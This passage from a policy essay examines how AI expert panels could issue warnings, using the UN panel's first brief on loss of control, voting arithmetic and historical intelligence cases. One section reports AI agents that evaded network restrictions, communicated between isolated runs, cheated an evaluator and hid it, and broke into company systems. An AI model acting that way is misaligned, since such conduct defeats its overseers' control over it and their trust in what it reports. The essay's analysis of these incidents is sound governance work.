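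The alert would be more useful for a danger that members know about and the Commission does not. Several members test advanced models for a living. But they may have signed confidentiality agreements with the companies that give them access, so they need to know beforehand whether an alert or an agreement takes priority.

### The UN panel's first brief

The UN panel has no regulator to alert. In its July report, the panel promised what the United Nations called "thematic briefs addressing developments as they arise". It published the first on 21 September 2026, 70 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

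The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers events between May and July. AI agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group.

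The brief's main argument distinguishes two ways an AI system can go wrong. It may give a bad answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, which its developers can often fix by making it more competent. Or it may consistently pursue a goal that its users did not intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as saying that, in this second case, better planning "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior".

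The members classify the July incident as a kind that gets worse as agents become more capable. This matters because a government that saw the break-in as a security lapse would expect such incidents to become rarer as companies tightened their networks. The members did find ordinary lapses in network isolation, password handling, monitoring and response, but they concluded that fixing these would not guarantee control over more capable agents.

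They described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and presented those methods as options. They made no recommendations and gave no probability or timing for a severe loss of control.

Proctor, the Joint Chiefs intelligence officer, would probably count this as a warning, though an incomplete one. The members explicitly called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a possible route to losing control, and they chose a good moment, when world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. But they addressed every member state at once, and Proctor thinks warnings work best when they go to the office that can act and the sender checks whether it did.

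Guterres issued a statement of support the same day and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. That day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway also adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. They must have negotiated it before the brief came out, so the brief can't have influenced it much. In November Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. None of these steps towards a response makes another break-in less likely by itself.

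By the end of September the panel had listed no other brief. Maria Ressa had told reporters in July that members had discussed one on children.

The first brief shows that 40 people can agree on something alarming within weeks if they have a documented incident to interpret. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators at METR had already established most of the facts. Members would find it much harder to write a brief on a danger that has not yet caused an incident, which is when a warning would be most useful.

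### When the chair speaks for himself

A chair can warn without waiting for the other members, as Bengio did at the July briefing when he talked about AI speeding up its own development. He said some people in the companies thought this could be 18 months to two years away. According to the United Nations transcript, he was agnostic "as a researcher" but saw it as his role to "raise a warning" that the world was not prepared.

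It is unclear whether he meant his role as a researcher or as co-chair of the panel whose report he was presenting. Ressa was more careful when she urged journalists to take the evidence to the public if governments failed to act, saying that she was "speaking not as a panel chair". But the statement issued in her name as co-chair warned that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high, as quoted in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel's executive summary does not go that far.

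This informal channel takes one person an afternoon, and the result is clearer than anything 40 people would sign. It also lets members keep the shared text cautious, because they know somebody will state the worrying part openly.

Other members, however, have no equivalent chance to disagree. Journalists had already reported Bengio's statement about catastrophic harm as the panel's finding, and a member who thought it exaggerated would have had to contradict the co-chair in public. The channel also depends on who holds the post. Rajendra Pachauri used the same freedom at the IPCC to call criticism of the glacier claim "voodoo science". If warnings come only from the chair, governments that want fewer warnings will try to appoint a less outspoken chair.

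Bengio's three posts create a further problem, because a minister could easily treat warnings shaped by one person's judgment as independent. She might hear him warn as chair of the Safety Report and again as co-chair of the UN panel, then learn that the EU panel, on which he also sits, had sent an alert. American agencies likewise agreed about Iraq's weapons partly because they had started from the same thin reports.

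A small change to the rules would remove much of the confusion by letting the chair warn in his own name and attach a count, for example "27 of the 40 members share this concern, and 13 do not." Members would have to agree only on the count, not on the warning. The body could collect their answers by email in a day.

### Warning as a separate job

A more radical answer is to stop asking consensus bodies to warn. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career as a warning analyst in the American government, wrote a training manual in the early 1970s that the US military's intelligence college later published in shortened form as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). She argued that a warning does not come from a majority vote. The analysts who have followed all the evidence about a possible attack may be few, and the rest will tend to assume that things will go on as before.

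Her point holds even if the majority is right that the danger is improbable. Suppose the 60 members of the EU panel vote on whether to send an alert about a model. An investigation would cost €2 million and would prevent a loss of €100 million if the danger were real, so it is worth paying for if the chance is above 2%. Thirty-five members put the chance at 1%, and 25 members, who have worked with similar models, put it at 10%. A majority votes against the alert. But the average is

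(35 × 1% + 25 × 10%) / 60 = 4.75%

and the expected saving of €4.75 million is more than twice the cost of investigating. If the 25 know more than the others, the case is stronger still. If they are the sort of people who always say 10%, it is weaker, which is a reason to keep records of who has been right.

*Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (2015), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, applied a related idea to the climate. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote it with colleagues from Britain, the United States, China and India. They argued that scientists usually ask what is most likely to happen, whereas a risk assessor should first ask what people most want to avoid, and then how likely it is. So they started from limits, such as the heat and humidity a human body can survive or the temperatures at which crops fail, and asked how the chance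 of crossing them would grow.

The table applies this to AI, with invented figures. In the outcome to avoid, AI agents spread across several companies' systems and nobody can remove them within a month.

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% |
| 2029 | 8% |
| 2031 | 25% |

If a government will not tolerate more than a 10% chance of disaster, it can see that the risk will reach that limit some time in 2030. If the necessary safeguards take two years to build, it has to start in 2028, although the chance of a disaster by the end of 2027 is only 2%. A forecast of only the most likely future would correctly include no such disaster this decade.

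This method still needs probabilities, which are hard to estimate well, but it makes disagreement easier to use. Experts who cannot agree on the odds can probably agree on what would be intolerable, and each can then name the year in which the chance of it would pass 10%. If their answers run from 2028 to 2045, a government learns that some of its experts think it is already time to start.

A consensus panel could work this way, but King and his colleagues wrote as a small group and did not have to negotiate the text with governments.

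The 2024 Carnegie proposal, which grew out of a workshop the Carnegie Endowment held that July with Oxford's AI governance researchers, also divides the work, but between two assessment bodies. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could be fast, scientifically independent and politically accepted at once. They wanted the UN to produce broad reports over several years with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. A separate body, led by independent scientists, would assess the risks of the most advanced AI every year and draw on more kinds of data. They named the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts for this body, and found drawbacks in each.

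Governments did almost the opposite at the UN. They created a panel of scientists who need no government's approval, while the Safety Report continued alongside it. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments confer. The concern about dilution looks too pessimistic so far, since the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, although the July report also had to cover agriculture, education and culture. Whether the panel lacks legitimacy will become clearer when it publishes a finding that a powerful government dislikes.

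The proposal would not have produced a warning office, because both of its bodies would assess research on a schedule and neither would be responsible for watching for sudden danger between reports.

### Too many alarms, or none heeded

An office whose only job is to warn will raise too many alarms, because its staff get much more blame for missing a disaster than for predicting one that does not happen. Officials will then stop listening. Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that people forgive false alarms more readily than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies, but ministers have less attention to spare than householders do.

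An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 AI developments need checking over ten years and 20 of them are real dangers. A warning office catches 90% of the dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless developments, while a cautious consensus panel catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%. Each alert leads to an investigation that costs 2 units and prevents any harm, and each danger that nobody investigates costs 100 units.

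| | Alerts sent | Real dangers stopped | Real dangers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning office, officials act on every alert | 116 | 18 | 2 | 432 |
| Consensus panel, officials act on every alert | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1,040 |
| Warning office, officials act on one alert in three | 116 | 6 | 14 | about 1,480 |

Only about one in six of the warning office's alerts is genuine, but the office is still by far the better choice if officials act on every alert. If they act on fewer than about three in five, the cautious panel does better. The objection about crying wolf therefore depends mainly on whether anyone still checks the next alert, not on the number of false alarms.

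Officials can also ignore a warning office that has not raised false alarms. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, the American agencies' National Intelligence Officer for Warning, put the chance of an Iraqi military operation against Kuwait at better than 60%. Other analysts were less alarmed, and Arab leaders were assuring Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Iraq invaded on 2 August. Allen's position let him warn on his own judgment, but it did not ensure that officials would act on his warnings.

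A warning office for AI would face both problems, and someone would also have to run it. If one government ran it, others would suspect its motives. If many governments ran it, some would want it to warn less, as Ireland wanted the interim Safety Report to be less negative. Pouget and colleagues expected that China, France and many poorer countries would care at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its risks, so an office that gave them only bad news would get little support from them.

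Governments could reduce the second problem by deciding in advance how they will respond to a warning. The EU could, for instance, require the Commission to reply to every qualified alert within 30 days and give its reasons, even if it chose to do nothing. AI companies already bind themselves in a similar way when they publish rules for what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

An international version of this idea surfaced in September, when Guterres drew attention to a call for governments to explore a new institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as dpa-AFX reported. A test result would trigger a meeting of states to decide what to do, without a panel first having to agree that a catastrophe was likely. But companies run many of the tests, and a government with a leading AI industry could dispute an awkward result,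 so the members would have to agree beforehand whose tests counted.
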